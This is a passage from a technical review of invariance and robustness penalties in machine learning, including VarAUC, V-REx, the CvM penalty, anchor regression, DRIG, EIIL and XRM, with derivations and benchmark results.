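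*Preserving AUC Fairness in Learning with Noisy Protected Groups* (2025) constrains differences in AUC between demographic groups and replaces the jump with a different curve, the logistic loss $\log(1+e^{-a})$. The logistic loss has no upper limit, so one badly ordered comparison can outweigh many others, whereas each comparison in the soft AUC contributes at most 1.

### What equal AUCs leave out

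AUC discards some information that matters in practice. Compare environment A with a new environment E, which has same-class distances of 0.5 and 0.6 and different-class distances of 0.7 and 0.8. Both have an AUC of 1, and their soft AUCs are equal at any sharpness because the gaps between distances are the same, so VarAUC is zero. But a real system usually accepts two photographs as the same person if their distance is below a fixed threshold, and no single threshold separates the classes in both environments. At 0.25 the system would reject every same-class pair in E, and at 0.65 it would accept every different-class pair in A. Pooling the eight pairs gives an AUC of only 0.75. V-REx would penalise the difference between the environments, since their mean losses are 0.025 and 0.1525.

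VarAUC can detect part of this difference in environments that mix the two types of class, because these environments compare pairs of both types with each other.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Threshold-Consistent Margin Loss for Open-World Deep Metric Learning*, study this problem in image search, where a threshold that works for coats may return many false matches for T-shirts. They define a score $U_i(d)$ for each class $i$ at threshold $d$, which combines the share of same-class pairs accepted with the share of different-class pairs rejected. Their measure of inconsistency over $T$ classes is

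$$\text{OPIS}=\frac{1}{T\,(d_{\max}-d_{\min})}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\int_{d_{\min}}^{d_{\max}}\big(U_i(d)-\bar U(d)\big)^2\,\mathrm{d}d,$$

where $\bar U$ is the average score. This is also a variance of performance, but at fixed thresholds. Among models that were already accurate, Zhang and colleagues found that greater accuracy tended to come with less consistent thresholds. An added loss on same-class pairs that were too far apart and different-class pairs that were too close reduced OPIS by up to 55%. A user of VarAUC who needs one threshold for everyone should therefore check it separately.

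### What the variance contains

Besides the mix of attributes, the variance of the soft AUCs reflects the two drawbacks of small subsets: differences between individual classes and noise from measuring only a few pairs. Let $M$ be the mix of attributes in a subset, $A_S$ the soft AUC that a very large sample of pairs from its classes would give, and $\sigma_S$ the standard error from using a small sample. Then

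$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat A)=\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[A_S\mid M]\big)}_{\text{attribute mix}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(A_S\mid M)\big]}_{\text{class difficulty}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\sigma_S^2]}_{\text{sampling noise}}.$$

Only the attribute term measures the weakness that VarAUC is meant to remove. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, derive the same noise term for differences in performance between demographic groups. On average, the measured variance equals the true variance plus the mean of the squared standard errors. After they corrected for this noise in a real dataset, differences between groups that had looked statistically significant no longer were.

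An approximation by Hanley and McNeil gives an idea of the noise in an AUC $A$ based on $n_1$ same-class and $n_0$ different-class pairs:

$$\sigma^2=\frac{A(1-A)+(n_1-1)(Q_1-A^2)+(n_0-1)(Q_2-A^2)}{n_1n_0},\qquad Q_1=\frac{A}{2-A},\quad Q_2=\frac{2A^2}{1+A}.$$

For ten pairs of each kind and an AUC of 0.9, as in a typical environment from the simulations, the standard error is about 0.07. This is the author's calculation from the formula, not a figure from Slavutsky and Benjamini. For comparison, *The utility of angiopoietin-2 and blood cell-derived biomarker indices*, a medical study of 193 patients, uses the same formula and gives an expected standard error of 0.047 for an AUC of 0.75.

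Sampling noise could account for most of the penalty. Suppose 10% of classes belong to the minority type, and the AUC is 0.92 for subsets of two majority classes, 0.83 for one class of each type and 0.60 for two minority classes, giving a mean of 0.90. The attribute mix then contributes a variance of 0.0021, and sampling noise contributes about 0.0054. Even if classes of the same type were all equally difficult, only 28% of the measured variance would come from the attribute. More than two-fifths of that 28% comes from subsets of two minority classes, and many updates contain no such subsets.

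The formula describes the exact AUC, so it is only a rough guide to the soft one. It also assumes independent observations. *Artificial Intelligence for Breast MRI Lesion Classification* warns that it may understate the uncertainty when several lesions come from one patient, and the same concern applies to pairs that share an image. Some people in the face recognition data may have only three photographs, and therefore three distinct same-class pairs, so drawing ten pairs repeats some of them. The estimate is also uncertain with so few pairs. In *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 1*, the formula agreed closely with a more detailed method across 40 datasets, but the two largest disagreements came from datasets with only 8 and 16 positive cases.

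The noise shrinks as the AUC rises, from a variance of 0.0055 at an AUC of 0.90 to 0.0028 at 0.95. Training can therefore lower the expected penalty by raising the AUC equally in every environment, without reducing the differences between them. If VarAUC improves a model, some of the benefit could come from this general pressure towards a higher AUC. An experiment that rewarded the average soft AUC without penalising the variance would help to separate this effect from that of balancing the environments, but Slavutsky and Benjamini did not include one.

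With 20 pairs of each kind, as in the experiments on real images, the formula gives a standard error of 0.05. With 100 pairs, it gives 0.02. Training could also subtract an estimate of the noise from the penalty, as Lum and colleagues do when they measure disparities, but VarAUC does not do this.

### Settings and tuning

In practice, Slavutsky and Benjamini minimise the standard deviation $s$ instead of the variance, for both VarAUC and V-REx. The gradient of $s$ is the gradient of the variance divided by $2s$, so any source of variation that raises $s$ shrinks the gradient from the other sources. In the worked case, the noise raises $s$ from 0.046 to about 0.087, which nearly halves the gradient from the attribute.

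The method's user must also choose $\lambda$ without knowing which attribute will shift. Slavutsky and Benjamini make an artificial attribute from the first principal component, the direction in which the training data vary most. They rank the examples along this direction, label the top 10% positive and the rest negative, and choose the settings that are most robust to a shift in this attribute. They run this search in a single repetition of each experiment, without using the attributes from the final tests, such as hair colour.

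The artificial attribute can be very different from the real one. In the simulations, items have a variance of 2.81 on each feature favouring type 1, 2 on each shared feature and 1.29 on each feature favouring type 2. The first principal component is therefore a combination of features favouring type 1. About 11% of type 1 items would fall in the top 10% on this component, but only 2% of type 2 items, so the artificial minority consists almost entirely of type 1 items, the real majority. This makes the test fairer, because tuning revealed little about the later shift, but the chosen $\lambda$ may not suit that shift.

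The search chose these values:

| Penalty | Simulations | Faces | Butterflies |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-REx | 3.0 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| VarAUC | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The two rows are not on the same scale, because one penalty measures loss and the other AUC, but the values for V-REx have a direct reading. With a standard deviation penalty and averaged losses, each environment's gradient has a weight of

$$1+\lambda\,\frac{\bar\ell_l-\bar\ell}{s},$$

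where $\bar\ell$ is the mean loss. An environment whose loss is two standard deviations above the mean has a weight of 7 in the simulations, 1.2 for butterflies and 1.02 for faces. On faces, V-REx was thus almost the same as sampling without a penalty, so that experiment reveals little about what a stronger penalty on losses would do.

Slavutsky and Benjamini tuned the learning rate for ERM and used it for all methods, which would favour ERM, the baseline, if it favoured any method. Their search for settings gave almost identical results for minorities of 5%, 10% and 30%, so they used the settings chosen for 10% in all three cases.

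### Penalties on other quantities

VarAUC keeps the form of V-REx and changes what it measures. Two other methods do the same for ordinary classification with recorded environments.

Jin, Mu and colleagues (2024), in *Invariant Correlation of Representation with Label*, are concerned with noise that differs between environments, such as snow that hides part of a dog in some photographs. Even an ideal model then has unequal losses. Their method, ICorr, penalises the variance across environments of

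$$\rho_e=\mathbb{E}_e\big[(f(x)-\mathbb{E}_e[f(x)])\,y\big],$$

where $f(x)$ is the model's output. Noise that is independent of the label and simply adds to the output leaves this quantity unchanged.

Jin and colleagues test the idea on the two-value version of Colored MNIST on which IRMv1 had failed. Without noise, V-REx and ICorr both find the predictor that uses only the digit. They then add random noise to both inputs, with a different mean and variance in each environment. With this noise and infinitely strong penalties, IRMv1 and V-REx output zero for every input, while ICorr still relies on the digit.

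The advantage was smaller with neural networks on coloured digits. With noise in one training environment and a clean test set, mean accuracy over 100 runs was 53.7% for ICorr, 43.2% for V-REx and 35.4% for ERM. Guessing would give 50%. Without noise in training, ICorr scored 68.3% and V-REx 69.0%.

Despite its name, ICorr compares covariances, because $\rho_e$ is not divided by the standard deviations of the output and the label. In the linear example used for IRM, the covariance between the cause $X_1$ and $Y$ differs between environments, so ICorr would penalise the causal predictor, as V-REx does, even though the true correlation is 0.71 in both environments. But a true correlation would fall when noise is added to the input, which is the case ICorr is designed to handle. AUC has the same weakness. If one group of photographs is blurrier than another, even the best representation may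 have a lower AUC on the blurrier group, and VarAUC would penalise it.

Fishr, which Ramé, Dancette and Cord (2021), in *Fishr*, introduced, compares gradients. Each training example has its own gradient, and the method computes the variance $v_e$ of these gradients in environment $e$, separately for each weight. With $m$ environments and a mean of $\bar v$, the penalty is

$$\frac1m\sum_{e=1}^{m}\lVert v_e-\bar v\rVert^2.$$

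Fishr's connection with V-REx is easiest to see in the last layer of a binary classifier. If the model gives a probability $p$ and the label $y$ is 0 or 1, an example's gradient is $p-y$ for the constant term and $(p-y)z_j$ for the weight on feature $z_j$. The mean square of the first is the squared-error risk, and the mean square of the second is the same risk with more weight on examples where $z_j$ is large in magnitude. Matching both across environments therefore equalises the risk overall and feature by feature, and Ramé and colleagues describe Fishr as a feature-adaptive version of V-REx.

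On Colored MNIST, with settings tuned for IRM, Fishr reached a test accuracy of 71.2%, compared with 67.2% for V-REx. When Ramé and colleagues chose the settings using data from the test environment, Fishr averaged 70.8% on DomainBed, a collection of seven image datasets, compared with 68.7% for ERM and 68.2% for V-REx. Much of the gain over ERM came from Colored MNIST. On the other six datasets, Fishr averaged 71.1% and ERM averaged 70.5%.

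Fishr would have trouble with randomly sampled classes. Its estimates of gradient variance are noisy, so Ramé and colleagues smooth them with a moving average for each environment over many updates. Hierarchical sampling draws new environments every time, so there are no earlier values to average. Easy different-class pairs would also add only zeros to the gradients. Slavutsky and Benjamini did not test Fishr or ICorr, so it is unknown whether either would work as well as VarAUC in verification.

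## Building environments by reweighting one dataset

Regression problems have no classes to sample because the label $Y$ is a number. For these problems, Yang and colleagues use the model's own predictions to decide which examples from a single dataset go into each environment.

### Environments from predictions

Let $g(X)$ be the model's prediction. Each threshold $s$ defines an environment containing only the examples with $g(X)\le s$. If the model predicts house prices, one environment contains the houses with predictions up to 100,000, another contains those up to 200,000, and the last contains the whole dataset. The environments overlap, and they change during training because the predictions change.

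Keeping some examples and dropping others is a special case of reweighting. A weight $w(x)\ge 0$ with an average of 1 changes the joint distribution from $p(x)\,p(y\mid x)$ to

$$\big[w(x)\,p(x)\big]\;p(y\mid x).$$

The weight does not depend on $y$, so it changes how often each input occurs but not $P(Y\mid X)$. The environments therefore differ only by covariate shift. Selecting houses by their actual price would also change the relationship between size and price. Among houses that sold for less than 200,000, for example, the large ones are mostly those that sold unusually cheaply.

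Because the weight depends on $x$ only through the prediction, the distribution of $Y$ at each level of prediction also stays the same. Write

$$\sigma_g^2(t)=\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-g(X))^2\mid g(X)=t\big]$$

for the mean squared error among examples with prediction $t$. Reweighting changes how common each prediction is but not the error at that prediction. If $\sigma_g^2(t)$ is the same for every $t$, all the environments must have the same risk.

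The converse also holds. Raising the threshold slightly adds a thin slice of examples to the environment. If the errors in that slice were larger than average, the risk would rise, so equal risks at every threshold require the same mean squared error in every slice. Equal risks at all thresholds therefore guarantee equal risks under any other reweighting by prediction, so there is no need to search for the worst one.

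### The CvM penalty

The Cramér–von Mises (CvM) penalty combines the conditions for all thresholds. Let $r(u)$ be the risk among the fraction $u$ of examples with the lowest predictions, so that $r(1)$ is the overall risk. Yang and colleagues define the penalty as the first integral below, and substituting $u=P(g(X)\le s)$ gives the second:

$$T(g)=\int\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-g(X))^2\,\mathbf 1\{g(X)\le s\}\big]-r(1)\,P(g(X)\le s)\Big)^2 dP_g(s)=\int_0^1 u^2\,\big[r(u)-r(1)\big]^2\,du,$$

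where $P_g$ is the distribution of the predictions. Training minimises $\mathbb{E}[(Y-g(X))^2]+\lambda T(g)$.

The second form shows that the CvM penalty resembles V-REx, since both average squared deviations of environments' risks. Unlike V-REx, the CvM penalty measures deviations from the overall risk rather than from the mean of the environments' risks, and its factor $u^2$ gives small environments little weight. Keeping the examples above each threshold instead of those below would give exactly the same penalty.

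Suppose the mean squared error is 1 for the lower half of predictions and 3 for the upper half, so the overall risk is 2. The risk $r(u)$ is 1 up to $u=0.5$ and then rises to 2, which gives a penalty of $1/12$, or about 0.083. If the error instead alternated between 1 and 3 over successive tenths of the predictions, the penalty would be only 0.0033. V-REx would give a variance of 1 in both cases if each tenth were an environment. The CvM penalty is therefore much more sensitive to broad trends in the error than to rapid changes.

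The appropriate value of $\lambda$ depends on the units of $Y$. Measuring $Y$ in units ten times smaller multiplies the risk by 100 and the penalty by 10,000, so $\lambda$ must be 100 times smaller to have the same effect.

For a finite dataset, computing the penalty requires little more than sorting the predictions. To train neural networks, Yang and colleagues replace the cut-off at each threshold with a sigmoid, as VarAUC does for the AUC.

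### The worst case behind the penalty

The penalised risk is also a kind of worst-case risk. Let $u(x)$ be the rank of an example's prediction, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. Any sufficiently smooth function $h$ of the rank defines a reweighting

$$w_h(x)=1+h(u(x))-\int_0^1 h(v)\,dv,$$

whose average is 1. Write $Q_h$ for the reweighted distribution. For any model $g$ and any $\lambda>0$, Yang and colleagues prove that

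$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-g(X))^2\big]+\lambda T(g)=\sup_h\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{Q_h}\big[(Y-g(X))^2\big]-\frac{1}{4\lambda}\int_0^1 h'(u)^2\,du\Big\}.$$

The right-hand side is the maximum, over reweightings, of the risk minus a penalty for weights that change steeply with rank. A larger $\lambda$ lowers this penalty and so allows stronger reweightings.

In the example with errors of 1 and 3, the worst weights rise from $1-\lambda/4$ at the lowest prediction to $1+\lambda/4$ at the highest. At $\lambda=4$ they run from 0 to 2 and raise the risk from 2 to 2.67. Subtracting the 0.33 penalty for reweighting leaves 2.33, which equals $2+4T(g)$.

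With $\lambda$ above 4, some of these weights are negative, as in MM-REx, and no real dataset could have such a distribution. The penalised risk is then only an upper bound on the worst case over real reweightings. Yang and colleagues show that it equals that worst case whenever $\lambda\le 1/(4\sqrt{T(g)})$. Their linear experiment uses $\lambda=10^6$, which meets this condition only if $\sqrt{T(g)}$ is at most $2.5\times 10^{-7}$.

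The theorem covers only a narrow set of shifts, those that reweight the data by the model's prediction. These shifts leave the mix of inputs at each prediction level unchanged. If a house-price model makes large errors on old houses, for example, the theorem does not cover a shift that makes old houses more common at every predicted price. It also excludes any change in $P(Y\mid X)$. Each model's predictions define different reweightings, so the set of covered shifts also depends on the model.

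### Recovering the causal predictor

A very strong penalty can do more than protect against these reweightings. Suppose $Y$ arises as

$$Y=g_0(X)+\varepsilon,$$

where $g_0$ uses only the direct causes of $Y$, and the noise $\varepsilon$ has a mean of zero and is independent of $g_0(X)$. The error of the causal predictor $g_0$ is then $\varepsilon$, whose mean square is the same at every prediction, so $g_0$ has no CvM penalty. The inputs may include effects of $Y$. A hidden variable may also influence both $Y$ and some of the inputs, provided $\varepsilon$ remains independent of $g_0(X)$.

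The assumption about the noise replaces information from recorded environments, and it can easily be wrong. If expensive houses have less predictable prices than cheap ones, the causal predictor has larger errors at high predictions, so it incurs a penalty. V-REx needed a similar assumption of equal noise. When the assumption fails, a strong CvM penalty leads to whichever predictor has the lowest risk among those with constant squared error.

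Other predictors may also have constant squared error. To rule them out, Yang and colleagues assume orthogonality, meaning that $\mathbb{E}[g(X)\varepsilon]=0$ for every predictor $g$ with no penalty. The risk of any such predictor is then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-g(X))^2\big]=\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon^2]+\mathbb{E}\big[(g_0(X)-g(X))^2\big],$$

which is lowest when $g=g_0$. Under these two assumptions, if the minimisers converge as $\lambda$ grows, they converge to the causal predictor. A single dataset cannot show whether orthogonality holds.

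Orthogonality fails in the familiar case where $X$ and $Y$ are jointly Gaussian. The error of the least-squares predictor is then independent of $X$, so this predictor has no CvM penalty. It also has the lowest risk, so it minimises the penalised objective for every $\lambda$. In the linear example used for IRM, where $X_1$ causes $Y$ and $Y$ causes $X_2$, the data in each environment are jointly Gaussian. With only the environment in which $\sigma^2=10$, the CvM method would choose $0.091X_1+0.909X_2$, as ERM does.

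The penalty also gives a statistical test of whether a model's squared error is constant across its predictions, provided the test data were not used to fit the model. Passing the test does not show that the model is causal, because the least-squares predictor also meets this condition in the Gaussian case.

### A linear test

Yang and colleagues test recovery with a similar chain of variables but with noise that is far from Gaussian:

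$$X_1\sim N(0,1),\qquad Y=2X_1+\varepsilon_Y,\qquad X_2=\tfrac12Y+\varepsilon_2.$$

The noise $\varepsilon_Y$ is always close to 2 or −2, and $\varepsilon_2$ is always close to 1.5 or −1.5, with equal probability for each sign. The causal predictor is $2X_1$.

With unlimited data, least squares would give about $1.39X_1+0.61X_2$, with error $0.69\varepsilon_Y-0.61\varepsilon_2$. When the two noise terms have the same sign, they partly cancel in the error but reinforce each other in the prediction, so extreme predictions tend to be more accurate. The mean squared error is about 3.1 where the prediction is 0 and 2.1 where it is 4, a difference the penalty can detect.

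The test shifts change only how $X_2$ depends on $Y$. One reverses the sign of the effect, another triples the noise in $X_2$ and doubles the effect, and the last both reverses and doubles the effect. These are the mean squared errors over 20 repetitions with 2,000 training examples each:

| Method | No shift | Reversed effect | Tripled noise | Reversed and doubled effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 2.86 | 9.17 | 8.93 | 13.86 |
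| CvM, $\lambda=10^6$ | 4.01 | 4.03 | 4.02 | 4.01 |

The CvM method almost exactly recovers $2X_1$, but its error is 40% higher than ERM's when nothing shifts. Under all three shifts, ERM does worse than always predicting the mean of $Y$, which would give an error of about 8.

These shifts change $P(Y\mid X)$ because $X$ includes $X_2$, so the worst-case theorem does not cover them. The protection comes entirely from recovering the causal predictor. The three chosen shifts also favor that predictor, which has the lowest worst-case error across them of any linear model.

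### A nonlinear test

Recovery was only partial in a harder test with a small neural network. The cause $Z$ is uniform between −2 and 2, $Y=\log(1+e^Z)$ plus skewed noise, and a further variable equals $Y$ plus noise of the same kind. The network receives only the sum and the difference of the cause and this effect, so it has to separate them itself. The shifts again change only the effect, and the causal predictor has an error of about 1 throughout. Yang and colleagues report these averages over 50 repetitions:

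| | ERM | $\lambda=100$ | $\lambda=500$ | $\lambda=5{,}000$ | $\lambda=10{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from causal predictor | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Error, no shift | 0.50 | 0.84 | 1.07 | 1.46 | 1.67 |
| Error, reversed effect | 3.06 | 2.39 | 1.95 | 1.84 | 2.05 |
| Error, tripled noise | 2.41 | 1.19 | 1.24 | 1.58 | 1.87 |
| Error, reversed and doubled effect | 5.01 | 4.08 | 3.01 | 2.30 | 2.64 |

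Every penalty strength tested improved on ERM under every shift. But the variance of $Y$ in this design is about 1.35, so always predicting the mean would give an error of about 1.35 in all four settings. At $\lambda=5{,}000$, which gives the lowest worst-case error in the table, the network does worse than this constant prediction in every setting. At $\lambda=100$, it does better than the constant prediction when there is no shift and when the noise is tripled, but not when the effect reverses.

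A larger $\lambda$ can hurt because even the causal predictor has a nonzero penalty when it is computed from a sample. Another function may have a slightly smaller sample penalty by chance, and a large $\lambda$ can make this difference outweigh a much worse fit. The theory therefore requires $\lambda$ to grow with the number of examples $n$, but more slowly than $n$ itself. Balancing two terms in the error bound suggests making $\lambda$ proportional to $\sqrt n$, but doesn't determine the constant. Yang and colleagues have no rule for choosing $\lambda$ from the training data, and here the $\lambda$ that gave the predictor closest to the causal one did not give the lowest worst-case error.

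### Anchor regression and DRIG

The benchmarks in these experiments use recorded differences within the training data. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, use an anchor, a recorded variable such as location or time period that may influence the other variables but that none of them influences. For a linear model with coefficients $b$, let $P_A$ denote the part of the error that a linear function of the anchor can predict. Anchor regression minimises

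$$\mathbb{E}\big[\big((\mathrm{Id}-P_A)(Y-X^\top b)\big)^2\big]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\big(P_A(Y-X^\top b)\big)^2\big].$$

With $\gamma=1$, anchor regression is ordinary least squares. A larger $\gamma$ puts more weight on errors related to the anchor. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that the resulting estimator minimises the worst-case risk over shifts like those the anchor causes, up to a strength set by $\gamma$. If the anchor is an environment label, the method compares only the average error in each environment. *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* (2026) gives a two-environment example where anchor regression does not recover the causal coefficients even as $\gamma$ grows without limit.

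Distributional robustness via invariant gradients (DRIG), which Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb (2023), in *Causality-oriented robustness*, introduced, also uses changes in variance. It requires a reference environment with smaller disturbances than the others. If $R_0$ is the risk there and the weights $\omega_e$ sum to 1, the objective is

$$R_0(b)+\gamma\sum_e\omega_e\big(R_e(b)-R_0(b)\big).$$

With $\gamma=1$ this is the pooled risk. With two equally weighted environments and $\gamma=5$, it is $-1.5R_0+2.5R_1$, an extrapolation like those in MM-REx, except that the negative weight always falls on the reference environment. Shen and colleagues prove that, for linear causal models, DRIG minimises the worst-case risk over disturbances in the directions seen in training, with $\gamma$ setting their size. *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* (2025)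 shows that DRIG is optimal for disturbances beyond those directions only when they are extremely small.

These methods give different solutions on the linear example used for IRM. Every variable has a mean of zero in both environments, so the anchor regression penalty is zero and the method returns the ERM solution. The DRIG objective with $\gamma=5$ is the risk in an environment with $\sigma^2=35$, and its minimum is at $0.03X_1+0.97X_2$. This predictor works well if the noise keeps growing, but badly if the relationship between $Y$ and $X_2$ changes.

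The CvM penalty would also mislead on the pooled data. Large values of $X_1$ come mostly from the noisier environment, so the squared error of the causal predictor rises from about 14 when $X_1$ is near zero towards 20 when it is large. Yang and colleagues therefore propose eCvM, which computes the penalty within each recorded environment and averages the results. eCvM allows the error level to differ between environments, which V-REx would penalise. For linear models and Gaussian data, eCvM is zero exactly when the average of $(Y-g(X))\,g(X)$ is zero in each environment, which is also when the IRMv1 penalty is zero. In this example, eCvM therefore leads to $X_1$, as IRMv1 does.

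To compare the methods, Yang and colleagues added an anchor to their linear test. It takes the values −1, 0 and 1 and moves $X_2$ by 0.3 times its value. These are the average worst-case errors over 100 repetitions:

| Method | Worst-case error |
|---|---|
| ERM | 13.85 |
| DRIG | 12.68 |
| Anchor regression | 6.56 |
| CvM, ignoring the anchor | 4.22 |
| eCvM | 4.11 |
| DRIG with eCvM | 4.11 |
| Causal predictor | about 4.01 |

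A wider search over $\gamma$ might have improved anchor regression. The largest value tried was 100, at which anchor regression would still give $X_2$ a coefficient of about 0.22 even with unlimited data. DRIG and anchor regression would give the same result here if data were unlimited, because the anchor changes only the mean of $X_2$. DRIG probably did worse because it also responds to chance differences in variance between the groups. All the methods used the settings with the lowest test error.

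### Predicting gene expression

The test on real data uses gene activity measured in single cells from the human cell line RPE1. Yang and colleagues predict the activity of one gene from that of nine others, following a design by Shen and colleagues. The training data contain 11,485 untreated cells and 1,865 cells from ten environments, each with one of the ten genes suppressed. The test data come from 50 environments with a different gene suppressed, chosen because least squares fitted to untreated cells did worst there.

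To see how the methods depend on recorded environments, Yang and colleagues varied the number of suppression environments in training while keeping the total at about 5,000 cells. They report the worst error across the 50 test environments, averaged over 20 random draws:

| Suppression environments in training | Pooled least squares | Anchor regression | DRIG | eCvM | DRIG with eCvM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
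| 0 | 1.113 | – | – | 0.741 | – |
| 1 | 1.113 | 1.042 | 0.993 | 0.731 | 0.721 |
| 3 | 1.033 | 0.875 | 0.776 | 0.730 | 0.678 |
| 5 | 0.939 | 0.784 | 0.705 | 0.731 | 0.671 |
| 7 | 0.887 | 0.776 | 0.662 | 0.729 | 0.645 |
| 10 | 0.821 | 0.755 | 0.688 | 0.729 | 0.677 |

With no suppression environments, eCvM is the same as CvM on one dataset, and it reduced the worst-case error by a third. Adding recorded environments barely changed its result. DRIG improved steadily up to seven environments and overtook eCvM at five. Combining DRIG and eCvM gave the best result in every row where the combination was available. This fits the theory, since DRIG covers disturbances that can change $P(Y\mid X)$ and the CvM penalty covers reweightings that leave it unchanged.

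These figures again use each method's settings with the lowest worst-case test error. Without suppression environments, the best $\lambda$ was always $10^5$ or $10^6$, the two largest values tried, and raising the limit to $10^7$ made almost no difference. Nobody knows the true causal predictor for these genes, so the results measure robustness to the 50 test environments, not recovery of that predictor. One training environment also suppresses the gene whose activity the model predicts, which may violate the assumptions behind eCvM.

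Yang and colleagues did not test IRM or V-REx in any of these experiments, although both could have used the recorded suppression environments. Shen and colleagues compare the two methods' conditions in theory. If a hidden variable influences both the inputs and $Y$, the causal coefficients no longer satisfy IRM's condition, but they still have equal risks across environments as long as nothing disturbs $Y$ or the hidden variable. V-REx might therefore suit gene data better than IRM, but without an experiment it is unclear how either would compare with the CvM penalty.

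## Inferring or learning the environments from data

Random sampling produces informative environments only by chance, and rarely does so when the relevant attribute is uncommon. Other methods search for these environments, mostly by starting from a model's mistakes, because a model that relies on a spurious feature tends to fail on examples where that feature points to the wrong label.

### Splitting the data by a reference model's mistakes

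Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, propose a method of this kind, known as EIIL. It has three steps:

1. Train a reference model $\tilde\Phi$, usually by ERM.
2. Keep the reference model fixed and divide the training examples into two environments so that its IRMv1 penalty is as large as possible.
3. Train a new model on these environments with IRM or group DRO.

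IRMv1 changes the model to shrink the penalty, whereas the second step changes the environments to enlarge it. Each example $i$ has a probability $q_i(e)$ of belonging to environment $e$, and the search maximises

$$\sum_{e}\Big\|\nabla_{w\mid w=1}\,\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}q_i(e)\,\ell\big(w\,\tilde\Phi(x_i),\,y_i\big)\Big\|.$$

On Colored MNIST, this search separates the images that a colour-only reference model gets right from those it gets wrong. Colour agrees with the label in 85% of images across the two training environments combined. With labels of ±1 and half the squared error as the loss, the reference model therefore outputs ±0.7. Each image contributes its error times the model's output to the gradient. This contribution is −0.21 if the colour agrees with the label and 1.19 if it disagrees. The contributions cancel over the whole dataset, so the sums for the two environments are equal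 and opposite however the images are split. The search makes these sums as large as possible by putting all the negative contributions in one environment and all the positive ones in the other.

Colour predicted the label correctly for every image in one inferred environment and for none in the other, while the shape of the digit was correct for 75% of images in both. Between the original environments, the accuracy of colour differed by only 10 percentage points. IRM reached a test accuracy of 68.4% with the inferred environments and 65.5% with the original ones, compared with 13.8% for ERM.

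Apart from balancing, the split also helps because the environment where colour misleads counts as much as the other one in the total risk, although it holds only 15% of the images. The colour rule's error rates in the two environments are 0 and 1, which sum to 1, while the shape rule's sum to 0.5. An objective that adds the two risks therefore favours shape even without a penalty. With the original environments, V-REx favoured shape only with a strong penalty.

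On Waterbirds, Creager and colleagues used group DRO in the third step:

| Method | Average test accuracy (%) | Worst-group accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 97.3 | 60.3 |
| EIIL with group DRO | 96.9 | 78.7 |
| Group DRO with true group labels | 96.6 | 84.6 |

EIIL closed about three-quarters of the gap between ERM and group DRO with true labels. It put most images of landbirds on water and waterbirds on land in the same inferred environment, although the search had no information about backgrounds.

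Creager and colleagues split a large collection of online comments directly into those the reference model classified correctly and those it got wrong. Worst-group accuracy at detecting toxic comments rose from 61.6% to 67.0%, compared with 69.8% when group labels were available.

### Dependence on the reference model

EIIL works only if the reference model relies mainly on the spurious feature. Suppose Colored MNIST had less label noise, so that shape predicted the labels better than colour does. An ERM model would then rely on shape, and splitting the images by whether the model classifies them correctly would make shape right for every image in one environment and for none in the other. Colour would be right for 85% of images in both, so it would look like the invariant feature, and IRM would discard shape, which it should keep.

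Creager and colleagues tested this by varying the share of wrong labels. Above 20%, EIIL matched or beat IRM with the original environments. Between 10% and 20%, it did worse than IRM but better than ERM. Below 10%, ERM worked well and EIIL failed. When they replaced the reference model with a hand-coded rule that used only colour, EIIL did well at every level.

A reference model can also be too accurate. The ERM model on Waterbirds eventually classified all its training images correctly, leaving no mistakes to use for dividing them into environments. Creager and colleagues obtained better environments from partly trained models, and they suspect that networks first learn easy features such as background colour.

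Researchers must then decide when to stop training the reference model, and they usually do this using validation data with group labels, which the method was meant to replace. According to figures collected in Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2023), *Discovering Environments with XRM*, EIIL's worst-group accuracy without these labels is 64.5% on Waterbirds and 41.7% on CelebA, below ERM on both. With the labels, it is 78.7% on Waterbirds and 77.8% on CelebA.

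### Cross-risk minimisation

Pezeshki and colleagues designed cross-risk minimisation (XRM) to need no group labels in the training or validation data. It splits the training set randomly in half and trains one of two networks, called twins, on each half. Each example is therefore new to one twin, so that twin's prediction cannot come from memorising it.

Ordinary training would still not give a clean split. On Waterbirds, each twin would classify roughly half of the rarest group correctly, which would scatter that group across both environments. XRM therefore makes the twins more biased by changing labels during training. If the twin that has not trained on an example gives its preferred class a probability of $p$, XRM changes the example's label to that class with probability

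$$\frac{np-1}{n-1},$$

where $n$ is the number of classes. With two classes this is $2p-1$, so a guess at $p=0.5$ never changes a label and a prediction at $p=0.9$ changes it 80% of the time. Nothing happens if the prediction already matches the label.

If one twin confidently misclassifies a landbird over water as a waterbird, the other twin trains on that image with the label "waterbird" and relies more on the background. Its own mistakes then change labels for the first twin. Over time, the labels come to match the background more than the bird.

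After training, XRM uses the original labels to split the examples into two environments. One contains the examples that either twin misclassifies, and the other contains those that both classify correctly. XRM splits the validation data by the same rule. Pezeshki and colleagues choose the twins' settings that give the most changed labels at the end of training, because they take each change as a sign of reliance on a spurious feature. The procedure takes about as much compute as one ERM run.

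They then trained group DRO with one group for each combination of class and inferred environment. These are its worst-group accuracies (%), averaged over ten runs and measured on the true groups:

| Dataset | Class labels only | Human environment labels | XRM environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 67.3 | 86.5 | 88.1 |
| CelebA | 68.4 | 88.3 | 89.1 |
| MultiNLI (pairs of sentences) | 68.6 | 73.4 | 72.1 |
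| CivilComments (online comments) | 66.6 | 73.8 | 72.2 |
| Colored MNIST | 9.9 | 10.1 | 69.7 |
| MetaShift (photographs in varied contexts) | 72.5 | 80.3 | 77.5 |
| ImageNet with varied backgrounds | 78.3 | 78.2 | 78.2 |
| Average | 61.6 | 70.1 | 78.1 |

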